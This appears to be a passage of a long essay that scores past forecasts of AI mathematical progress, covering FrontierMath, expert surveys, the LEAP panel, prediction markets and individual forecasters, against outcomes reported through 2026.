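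A medal is also difficult to forecast because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* explains that people and machines find different problems hard. A forecaster could therefore judge the progress of AI correctly and still be wrong about the medal.

### FrontierMath in 2025: two errors and a good median

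The website AI Digest ran a survey of 421 forecasters from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most were early in their careers in AI and expected rapid progress. The 353 who forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 gave a median of 40%. The actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's review of the survey. That difference is well within chance, which can easily move a score by three points on a test of about 290 problems.

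But few of the forecasters deserve credit for the combined forecast's accuracy, which came from two errors that happened to cancel. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3 and raised the record from 2% to 24%. The median answer before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual outcome, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (AI Digest, 2025) notes that the record had already passed it by the end of 2024. The median answer afterwards was about ten points too high.

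The later forecasters may have overshot partly because the 24% came from OpenAI's own evaluation. Epoch AI, which produced the final figure, measured o3 at 18.7%. Forecasters did reasonably well at estimating their own uncertainty. Of the 132 who gave a valid 80% interval, 76.5% gave one that contained the outcome.

Professional knowledge of the test did not prevent forecasting errors. The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%, and thought 75% a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do graduate problems should have scored about 75%. But models failed some problems in the easier groups and solved some in the harder ones. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which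 covered an even bolder possibility, resolved no.

### FrontierMath in 2026: far too low

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, forecast scores on the same benchmark. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more.

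Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says this was more optimistic than most. The actual best score reached 40% by the end of 2025, a year before the first date in his forecast, and 94% by September 2026.

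The scores being compared cover the same tiers of FrontierMath, but the problems in those tiers have changed. The LEAP question covers Tiers 1–3, which made up the base set from the start, and leaves out the harder Tier 4. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the ranking of models stayed similar but their scores rose across the board.

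The correction could account for a large part of the rise. In the extreme case where no model could get credit for any of the 128 faulty problems among the original 300, a score of 40.7% on the old version would mean that the model had solved 71% of the sound problems.

FrontierMath contained more errors than anyone had suspected. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted known errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. Models had by then solved 57% of the problems at least once, and about 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 later proved sound. If the solved problems were mostly the sound ones, AI had already solved nearly every sound problem on the test at least once.

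Tier 4 scores rose at a similar pace. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems (31%), up from the previous record of 19%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had scored 98% by September 2026, or all but one of the 43 problems in the second version of Tier 4.

| Record | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version | Source |
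|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3, late 2024 | 2% | – | 1 | Epoch AI |
| o3, December 2024 | 24% (OpenAI's test) | – | 1 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | – | 1 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | 1 | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 87% | 88% | 2 | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | 94% | 98% | 2 | Todd; OpenAI |

Todd's forecast of 32% was too low even on the old version of the test, as was any lower forecast from the panel. The revision makes these forecasts look further off than they were, because a forecaster in 2025 had no reason to expect Epoch AI to correct so much of the test.

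### Why one method works one year and fails the next

Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while a model can solve almost nothing, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near 100%. Converting a score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), straightens this curve. If a model improves steadily on the log-odds scale, its score rises fastest when it is near 50%.

Suppose the log-odds rise by 2 every year from a starting score of 2%, and a forecaster always expects this year's gain in points to equal last year's:

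| Year | Actual score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – |
| 1 | 13% | – |
| 2 | 53% | 24% |
| 3 | 89% | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% (the rule gives 126%) |

The forecaster is 29 points too low in year 2 but only three points off in year 3, despite learning nothing in between. Real progress also comes in jumps, such as Minerva and o3, so a forecast made just before a jump looks much worse than one made just after it, which starts from the new level.

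The record score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% a year later, a gain of 38.7 points. In a straight-line forecast, it would rise by another three-quarters of that gain by September 2026, to about 70%. In log-odds, the record rose from −3.89 to −0.38, and adding three-quarters of that rise gives 2.26, or a score of about 91%. The actual score was 94%.

Todd gives a related explanation for his own miss. He had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A logarithmic curve works only for low scores. The FrontierMath record rose about 20-fold in 2025, and at that rate it would have reached 390% by September. A log-odds curve is nearly the same at low scores but never passes 100%.

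Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

The right curve is easy to pick once the answer is known. The 91% also depends heavily on starting before o3. If the line starts about a month later, from Epoch AI's score of 18.7% for o3, the log-odds method predicts 61% for September. The 94% comes from the corrected test, so part of its agreement with the 91% is luck.

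On MATH, the straight line was slightly more accurate. The record rose from 50.3% in June 2022 to 69.6% in June 2023. Extending that trend to the end of 2024 gives 99% with a straight line and 89% with a line in log-odds, and the actual record was 94.8%. A careful forecaster would have calculated several such curves and given a range wide enough to include them. For FrontierMath in September 2026, that range would have been roughly 57% to 91%.

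### What a test score shows about discovery

A model might score high because it has seen the answers. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has the statements of all 290 private problems in the first version of Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI withholds the other solutions, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Access to solutions can't explain the high scores in general, because only OpenAI has it and Anthropic's Fable 5 held the record in June 2026.

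Scores also depend on how the test is run. OpenAI reported that its small model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with the help of Python. Epoch AI ran the same model with its own software and got 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. A forecaster who doesn't know whose figure will count could be wrong by a factor of about three for that reason alone.

FrontierMath also marks only the final answer. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Jay Pantone accepted two solutions to his own problems as valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another contributor thought that models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. On other problems, an unproved assumption may well lead to the right answer and earn full marks, although it would leave a gap in the proof in a research paper.

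Even a sound solution to a test problem differs from a discovery, because someone has already solved the problem and knows that an exact answer exists. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering such problems and having new insights. There was a gap in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro could solve 31% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 but showed little promise on Epoch AI's open problems. By autumn, the best models had nearly perfect scores on FrontierMath, and AI had solved ten of those 49 open problems. Both abilities rose together, but nobody could have worked out the number of discoveries from the test scores alone.

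FrontierMath can no longer measure much more progress, because a model that gets everything right and a much better one would receive the same score. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced a replacement without an answer key, FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom selected and that were still open in August. AI systems must prove or disprove each problem in Lean within a fixed budget, so each one they solve is a new result.

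## How forecasts of solved open problems turned out

Predictions about open problems are much older than predictions about test scores. The best-known early prediction was far too optimistic, but most predictions since 2016 have been far too cautious.

### Early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Their program had recently proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and they expected the step from known theorems to new ones to be short.

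By 1968, no computer had discovered and proved an important new mathematical theorem, as Simon and Newell had predicted one would. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but they designed the proof and the computer worked through its cases. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s. The prediction came true 28 years late if that result counts as important, and 58 years late if nothing before the unit distance disproof does. Simon and Newell had also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997.

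Later forecasters allowed more time. In his 2000 essay *Rough Structure and Classification*, Timothy Gowers asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099 and thought computers would probably be better than people at proving theorems by then. In 2015 a panel of eminent mathematicians, including Terence Tao, discussed when computers would do research. Maxim Kontsevich was the only panelist to call human-level AI mathematics plausible in our lifetime, according to the post *Tao, Kontsevich and others on HLAI in math*.

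In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy made a much bolder forecast, that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. He based it on their having done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. He recalls that colleagues took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, and he now thinks the estimate was conservative. I would not credit the method, since a line can be drawn through any two points, but the date still looks good. AI has proved theorems that nobody had been able to prove, although no system can yet reliably prove whatever a good mathematician can.

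He made a milder misjudgement himself. In a 2024 review he described three ways for AI to help mathematics: formal proof, finding patterns in data, and language models. He thought all three were about equally promising and language models were the least mature. He now writes that language models have absorbed the other two.

### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked authors at leading AI conferences when machines will reach certain milestones. The two milestones in research mathematics are proving theorems fit for the top journals and solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem.

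*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 edition of the survey, which had 352 respondents. Only 31 of them answered the question of when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". Their combined answer was 43.4 years, or late 2059. Respondents also expected AI to take nearly 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest whose problems have known solutions.

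To get these dates, the researchers ask each respondent for three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. They fit a smooth curve to each person's points, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. The reported date can hide a lot of disagreement. If 40% of respondents are sure a milestone is less than ten years away and the rest are sure it is more than fifty years away, the reported date is more than fifty years away.

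The 2023 edition was much larger, with 2,778 respondents and around 250 estimates for each task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts of 22 years for theorems in top journals and 27 years for a Millennium Prize-level problem. Todd reports a median of about 2054 for such a problem in a further survey in December 2024.

| Survey | Respondents | Top-journal theorems | Problem of Millennium rank | Machines better at every task |
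|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2059 | Not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | – | – | 2060 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2045 | 2050 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 | – | About 2054 | – |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first report on the 2022 edition, gave 2059 for the last column. A later correction to the data moved that date by a year.

Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous problem, but it took less than three. By December 2024, the forecast was 29 years, which put the expected date four years later than the 2023 forecast had. That same month, OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months later.

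The surveys also defined success generously, counting a milestone as met once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, a solution to a Millennium Prize problem may already have been feasible in late 2025, which would make the forecasts slightly less accurate.

A 50% date leaves some chance of an earlier success. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 29 years implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. One surprise of that size would prove little about the respondents. But the dates they gave in 2023 were also inconsistent. A machine that does every task better than people can also solve hard mathematical problems, so the date for solving a Millennium problem can't sensibly come after the date for every task, yet the survey put it three years later. About 250 people answered the Millennium question and 1,714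 answered the one about every task, and the two groups probably overlapped a good deal. Many of those asked about a Millennium problem may have thought mainly of how hard it is for humans.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The first group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 34 years, while the second group gave the same chance within 17 years. If the mathematical questions had a similar bias, a better format might have shortened the 27-year forecast considerably, but even half of 27 years would have been far too long.

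It is harder to judge whether AI has reached the journal milestone. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, so AI can produce work of that standard. But people chose the problem, and the 2016 wording requires AI to generate the theorems too. There is little sign of that so far. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues proposed a "Birch Test" for AI conjectures, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, the AI must produce a conjecture without human steering, and the conjecture must be clear enough to state precisely and hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on.

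No major conjecture has passed the test. The closest may be Yang-Hui He's own discovery, with three colleagues, of "murmurations". These are wave-like patterns in data about elliptic curves, which are defined by certain cubic equations. Number theorists are still working on the resulting conjecture, but it did not pass because people steered the search that led to it.

### The LEAP panel

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, a year before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

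| Experts' answers | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10% or less | 30% or less |
| Median | 20% | 60% |
| Highest quarter | 50% or more | 81% or more |

The experts' median forecast was 10% for 2027. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and the public gave similar answers. Neither knowledge of AI nor a record of accurate predictions about world affairs visibly changed the typical forecast. But the "experts" were a broad group. Only 63 of the 277 were computer scientists, while 97 worked on policy at think tanks. Murphy and colleagues found that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on a survey, and this one had five questions.

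The medians for 2027 and 2030 are close to what a forecaster would get by assuming that AI changes nothing about the pace. People had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years since 2000. If solutions keep arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

Counting from September 2025, this rate gives a 9% chance by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians were 10%, 20% and 60%. So even if AI helped with every solution, the typical expert expected it to bring hardly any extra ones before 2030. The match may be a coincidence, and a rate calculated from a single event is very unreliable.

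Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, rejected the figure of one per 25 years because the problems are much older than the prize, about a century old on average by his estimate. One solution among seven problems of that age implies only about a 4% chance that any of the remaining six will be solved by the end of 2030. His own forecasts, which he didn't base on the past rate, were 40% for 2030, twice the median, and 80% for 2040.

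### The reasons forecasters gave

The panellists had to explain their answers, which makes it possible to see where the low forecasts went wrong.

Many people who made low forecasts relied on the slow rate at which open problems had been solved in the past. That rate came from people working without AI, and it would have been a sensible guide if they had kept working that way. Most people who made high forecasts ignored the rate or argued that AI would change it, and they were right.

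Others thought success in contests was weak evidence of research ability. One mathematician on the panel pointed out that Olympiad problems take gifted pupils an afternoon with known techniques, whereas Millennium problems "can consume entire careers without a solution". Several forecasters noted that AI could solve fewer than 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. Both observations were correct, but it was a mistake to assume that a problem that takes people a hundred times as long must also be many years further away for AI. Within about a year, AI had solved two Millennium problems and nearly all of Tier 4.

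Some forecasters believed that language models could never make major mathematical discoveries and that AI would need "entirely new architectures". Several suggested neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. Nothing the companies have published about the year's results describes a new architecture. Other forecasters expected better language models to be enough, if they were connected to tools such as Lean and helped by people. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in roughly this way. A language model connected to Lean could be called a neurosymbolic system, but developing it did not take the long period of basic research that the forecasts of new architectures assumed.

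One panellist thought that training a model beyond expert level might be a different kind of problem from training it to reach that level, because someone has to create suitable problems with rewards. This is Jacob Hilton's question about automatic problem generation, and the companies have not revealed whether they solved it or avoided it.

The claim that Millennium problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs" is the hardest to judge, because it may be true even though the forecasts based on it failed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof drew on years of human work on fluids with outside forces, so people may have supplied the main ideas. Nobody understands the Riemann proof well enough to say what new concepts it contains. If it contains several, the problem did need conceptual breakthroughs, and the forecasters underestimated AI's ability to make them.

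Two public statements also influenced the panel. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said his company and a group of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and expected to need "a year or year and a half". Panelists who gave high forecasts often cited this as strong evidence. In June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium problems, and one expert with a low forecast cited that.

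The longer of Hassabis's two periods ended in July 2026, and OpenAI solved the problem about two months later. He was right about the problem and almost right about the date, but wrong about the company. Mayland said Hassabis's statement influenced his own forecast more than anything else. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, and he thought others on the panel might have given the remark too little weight or never seen it.

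### One forecast, two opposite scores

Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, by far the lowest of his three answers, because according to him the question's full criteria count a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Clay waits two years after a solution is published, so a yes by the end of 2027 would have needed a published solution by the end of 2025. The question's short wording requires only that AI help to solve a problem, which it has already done.

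The criteria also require a panel of five specialists to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". LEAP's question therefore can't resolve yes before December 2028, even if the mathematics is clear.

Todd, who was also on the panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls this "woefully off". The table shows scores for all three forecasts for 2027, assuming he was answering the same question as the others.

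| Forecast for 2027 | Chance given | Brier score if a correct proof counts | Brier score if Clay must accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, median | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Todd | 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Mayland | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

The official scores will probably reverse this ranking and put Mayland first of the three, because he read the rules closely and said almost nothing about the mathematics. Todd judged his own forecast by the mathematics, which is the more useful test for anyone who wants to know about AI. He missed partly because he had not expected AI to master FrontierMath so soon.

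The Clay rule is less of an obstacle for 2030, because a solution that a journal publishes by the end of 2028 could still satisfy it. Some of the low answers for 2030 may therefore reflect doubts about journals and committees more than about AI, and the published medians don't separate the two.

### Prediction sites

On 12 July 2025, a week before AI companies announced gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, Manifold's Millennium market stood at 31%. This was higher than the LEAP experts' 20%, even though Manifold had an earlier deadline (the start of 2030) and much stricter conditions on the AI's independence. Spread evenly over the remaining time, 31% implies about an 8% chance each year, compared with a historical rate of about 4%. Traders thus expected AI on its own to be roughly twice as productive as all mathematicians had been, and even this underestimated AI's mathematical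 progress. The market may still resolve no if journals are slow or the AI's independence remains in dispute.

Metaculus's forecasts appear worse. On 19 June 2026, a month after the unit distance disproof, its users' median date for an independent AI solution to appear in a peer-reviewed journal was still December 2035. They gave a 26.5% chance that this would happen before 2030, lower than Manifold's traders had given a year earlier, and a 7.3% chance that it would take until after 2070.

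But only 17 people had made a forecast since the question opened in October 2024. Some of them may not have looked at it again after the first week, and one or two changed forecasts could have moved the median by years. The median was 2035, but a quarter of the combined probability was before 2030 and another quarter was after August 2045, a range almost as wide as LEAP's. The condition about a journal may justify a year or two of the nine-year delay, but not all of it.

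Neither price is a good measure of what careful forecasters knew at the time, because Manifold uses mostly play money and Metaculus had too few participants. Barnett's market on "important" conjectures, priced at 76% in spring 2025, better shows how much a forecast depends on its target. Its traders thought it likely that AI would solve something important before 2030 and document it properly, while the Millennium market's traders thought it unlikely that AI would solve one of the six most famous open problems. The two views were consistent, but the second turned out to be wrong about which problems AI could solve.

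### Individual forecasters

In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt gave 3 to 1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, on its own and at about the cost of human experts. He stood to lose three times what he could win, so the bet made sense for him only if he put AI's chance of success below 25%. In February 2026, three months before the unit distance disproof, he wrote in his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* that he expected to lose. The bet is still open, and Litt could win if AI doesn't meet the conditions on cost and independence.

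Todd judges that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the year's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right on the broad question of whether AI would soon do important mathematics, but his accuracy is hard to measure because Todd gives neither a probability nor an exact date from him. A confident forecast without those details can get credit if it comes true, but is hard to score as wrong if it doesn't.

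Hilton wrote in 2025 that superhuman mathematical AI would plausibly arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s. About a year later, in a post for mathematicians, he wrote that "if anything, I was underestimating the pace of progress". He now expects AI to be superhuman at purely formal problems, such as proving theorems, before the end of the decade. He reasons that better algorithms, more computation and more data have driven rapid progress for five years and seem unlikely to stall soon. He helped create GSM8K, a set of mathematical test problems from 2021 that AI had made essentially obsolete by the end of 2023.

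His forecast has not come true yet. He described a system that could prove in a couple of hours almost anything a mathematician could prove in ten years. In October 2026 OpenAI's model produced results on only 9% of the open problems it tried. This gives no reason to think that such a system already exists, though it is not a direct test, because some of the remaining problems may be too hard for a mathematician to solve in ten years.

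In the same post, Hilton imagined a future in which AI is far better than people at all mathematics and mathematicians choose its targets. He wrote that they might have to decide between a 10% chance of settling the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and a 1% chance of settling the Riemann hypothesis. He meant the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast, but they show how hard the Riemann hypothesis seemed even to someone who expected very fast progress. It is much too early to check his prediction that an initial flurry of results will be followed by generations in which old conjectures are rarely proved.

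Jacob Tsimerman expects the change even sooner. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he felt quite confident AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He gave no date, so nobody can mark the forecast wrong in 2028, or perhaps even in 2030. It covers everything mathematicians do, which is much more than solving open problems.

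Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks and progress of AI, left much less room for argument. In January 2026 she published five pairs of tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In the mathematical pair, the easier task was to solve the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and the harder was to write, "from scratch", a paper publishable in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

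In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored the forecasts early. Several AI systems had completed the easier task in July by earning perfect marks at the Olympiad, which gave Cotra a Brier score of 0.04 for that forecast. She had thought that AI had clearly completed the harder task too, but when she said so publicly, several people objected that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. She then called the outcome ambiguous, but said the task was "beaten in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. If the task counts as completed, her Brier score for that forecast is 0.64.

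OpenAI's October papers have strengthened the case for counting it. A doubter would still want a respected journal or conference to accept one of them without a human rewriting it first.

Cotra's other pairs help explain why so many people underestimated mathematics in particular. She judged AI to be a little ahead of her forecasts at playing and designing games, roughly on schedule at making videos and organising events, and "clearly well ahead" in mathematics. A general tendency to underestimate AI would have produced errors of similar size in every category. No AI had planned a wedding for 100 guests, and she thought poor reliability and judgement would make this very hard. No checker can reject a bad wedding plan in seconds and let the system try again. Her ten tasks are a small sample, and she says she chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

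### The forecasts together

The table lists the forecasts by date. "Open" means that the deadline has not passed or that the official conditions are not yet met.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted date or chance | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1958 | By 1968 | Wrong; 1996 at the earliest |
| Gowers: computers better than people at proofs | 2000 | By 2099 | Open; progress faster than this requires |
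| Kontsevich: human-level AI mathematics plausible | 2015 | In our lifetime | Open; looks right |
| AI researchers: routine top-journal theorems | 2016 | 2059 | Standard reached, but people mostly chose the problems |
| Szegedy: computers surpass people at proofs | 2020 | By 2030 | Open; looks right or slightly late |
| AI researchers: routine top-journal theorems | Autumn 2023 | 2045 | As for 2016 |
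| AI researchers: problem of Millennium rank | Autumn 2023 | 2050 | Happened in 2026 |
| AI researchers: problem of Millennium rank | December 2024 | About 2054 | Happened in 2026 |
| Hassabis: Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem | January 2025 | By about July 2026 | OpenAI solved it in September 2026 |
| Litt: no AI papers equal to the best of 2025 | March 2025 | Not by 2030, at 3 to 1 | Open; Litt expects to lose |
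| Barnett's market: an important conjecture | Spring 2025 | 76% before 2030 | Open; waits for a qualifying article |
| Clay's president: AI has nothing serious to say on the problems | June 2025 | "Very far away" | Wrong within 15 months |
| Manifold: AI alone solves a Millennium problem | July 2025 | 31% before 2030 | Open; publication and independence unsettled |
| Schmidt: rapid progress in mathematics | July 2025 | No exact date reported | Right, in Todd's judgement |
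| Hilton: superhuman mathematical AI | 2025 | Late 2020s or early 2030s | Open; Hilton now expects it sooner |
| LEAP experts: AI helps solve a Millennium problem | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Happened in 2026; official yes in December 2028 at the earliest |
| Mayland: the same question | 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 | The same |
| Todd: AI solves a Millennium problem | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 | Happened in 2026; not yet official |
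| Cotra: hardest Olympiad problem | January 2026 | 80% by end of 2026 | Happened in July |
| Cotra: paper fit for a top journal or conference | January 2026 | 20% by end of 2026 | Ambiguous; "beaten in spirit" |
| Ryu: substantial discoveries with AI's help | Spring 2026 | In about a year | Happened within months |
| Metaculus: independent AI solution in a journal | As of June 2026 | December 2035 | Open; waits for a journal |
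| Tsimerman: AI superhuman at mathematicians' work | July 2026 | "Very shortly" | Open; no date to score |

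## What past accuracy says about the next prediction

Most forecasts of AI mathematics since 2016 predicted slower progress than occurred. That record justifies believing the fastest new forecast only if the forecasts we know about are a fair sample, their errors didn't all come from the same surprise, and whatever caused the errors is still present.

### Which forecasts people remember

Suppose 1,000 people each pick a random year between 2026 and 2075 as the year AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis. About 20 of them will pick 2026. If the proof comes that year, those 20 will seem to have understood AI better than everyone else, although they knew no more than the other 980. Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics may have come from real insight, but we can't tell from one success.

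Accuracy looks much worse in collections that include failed predictions. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 predictions about that year, and nine of them expected too much too soon. Taylor warns that this sample is skewed too, because people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot. One of the nine came from Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but his forecast was still a much better guide than that of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024. AI solved one of the problems eight months after his deadline, about 28 years earlier than the researchers had predicted.

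A tournament is a fairer sample because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned one from Metaculus, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias towards predicting progress that was too fast or too slow. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto acknowledges that some of those other measures had little to do with AI progress.

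In mathematics, predictions that AI will find a proof resemble the benchmark questions, so the split suggests treating them differently from predictions of a journal paper or a prize.

The tournament forecasts were also not very accurate. On a scale where 0 means no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all comparable questions on Metaculus. When forecasts overestimated progress, the outcome fell below their 10th percentile more than half the time. If the forecasts were well calibrated, that would happen in only a fifth of such cases. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini likewise found overconfidence on all sides when he scored people's forecasts about AI. Correcting for overconfidence means widening a forecast's range, not necessarily moving its date earlier.

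### One surprise, counted many times

Benjamin Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were both far too low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, but he reports that it reached 53% a year before that. Both forecasts were too low largely because he gave too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024.

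An invented example shows how much correlation between outcomes matters. Someone thinks forecasters are equally likely to be unbiased, with AI beating half of their forecasts, or biased, with AI beating 80%. If AI then beats ten independent forecasts in a row, the probability of bias rises from 50% to 99%. If the ten outcomes are so correlated that they count as only two independent tests, it rises to 72%. The outcomes of the 2025 and 2026 forecasts were strongly correlated, so they are closer to the second case.

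### Errors that changed direction

Bill Gasarch, a complexity theorist, has scored his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was too early. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, and OpenAI released its proof that October. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, calls the last forecast "right literally but wrong really", because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years. Moving his later forecasts back because the first was too early would have made them less accurate.

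The AI Impacts surveys show the same kind of change across a whole profession. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 edition and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median respondent expected and six later. When he graded the 2022 edition, which asked the same kind of researcher the same questions, he found that nine milestones had come early and none late. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% ranges, and three had already happened when the researchers answered.

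Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded suitable for a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. "Platt's law" is a joke that people always put transformative AI about 30 years away. The surveys' forecasts for a Millennium problem fit this pattern well, at 27 years away in 2023 and about 29 in December 2024.

Even forecasts that the same people make at the same time can have different errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in AI Digest's 2025 survey, the median forecast was 20 points too low for the cybersecurity test Cybench but almost exactly right for FrontierMath. Adding 20 points to every forecast would have corrected the Cybench forecast but made the FrontierMath forecast about 20 points too high.

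### Whether the trend will continue

A correction for past error has to come from the same kind of forecaster answering the same kind of question. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 overestimated the wait for a Millennium problem by a factor of about 17. Dividing by 17 would shorten a new forecast of 30 years to less than two, but it would also shorten a company leader's "within a year" to three weeks.

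Some evidence suggests the fast trend is continuing. Todd's forecasts improved once he stopped allowing for a return to the slower trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast how long a software task AI could complete. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says her forecast seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

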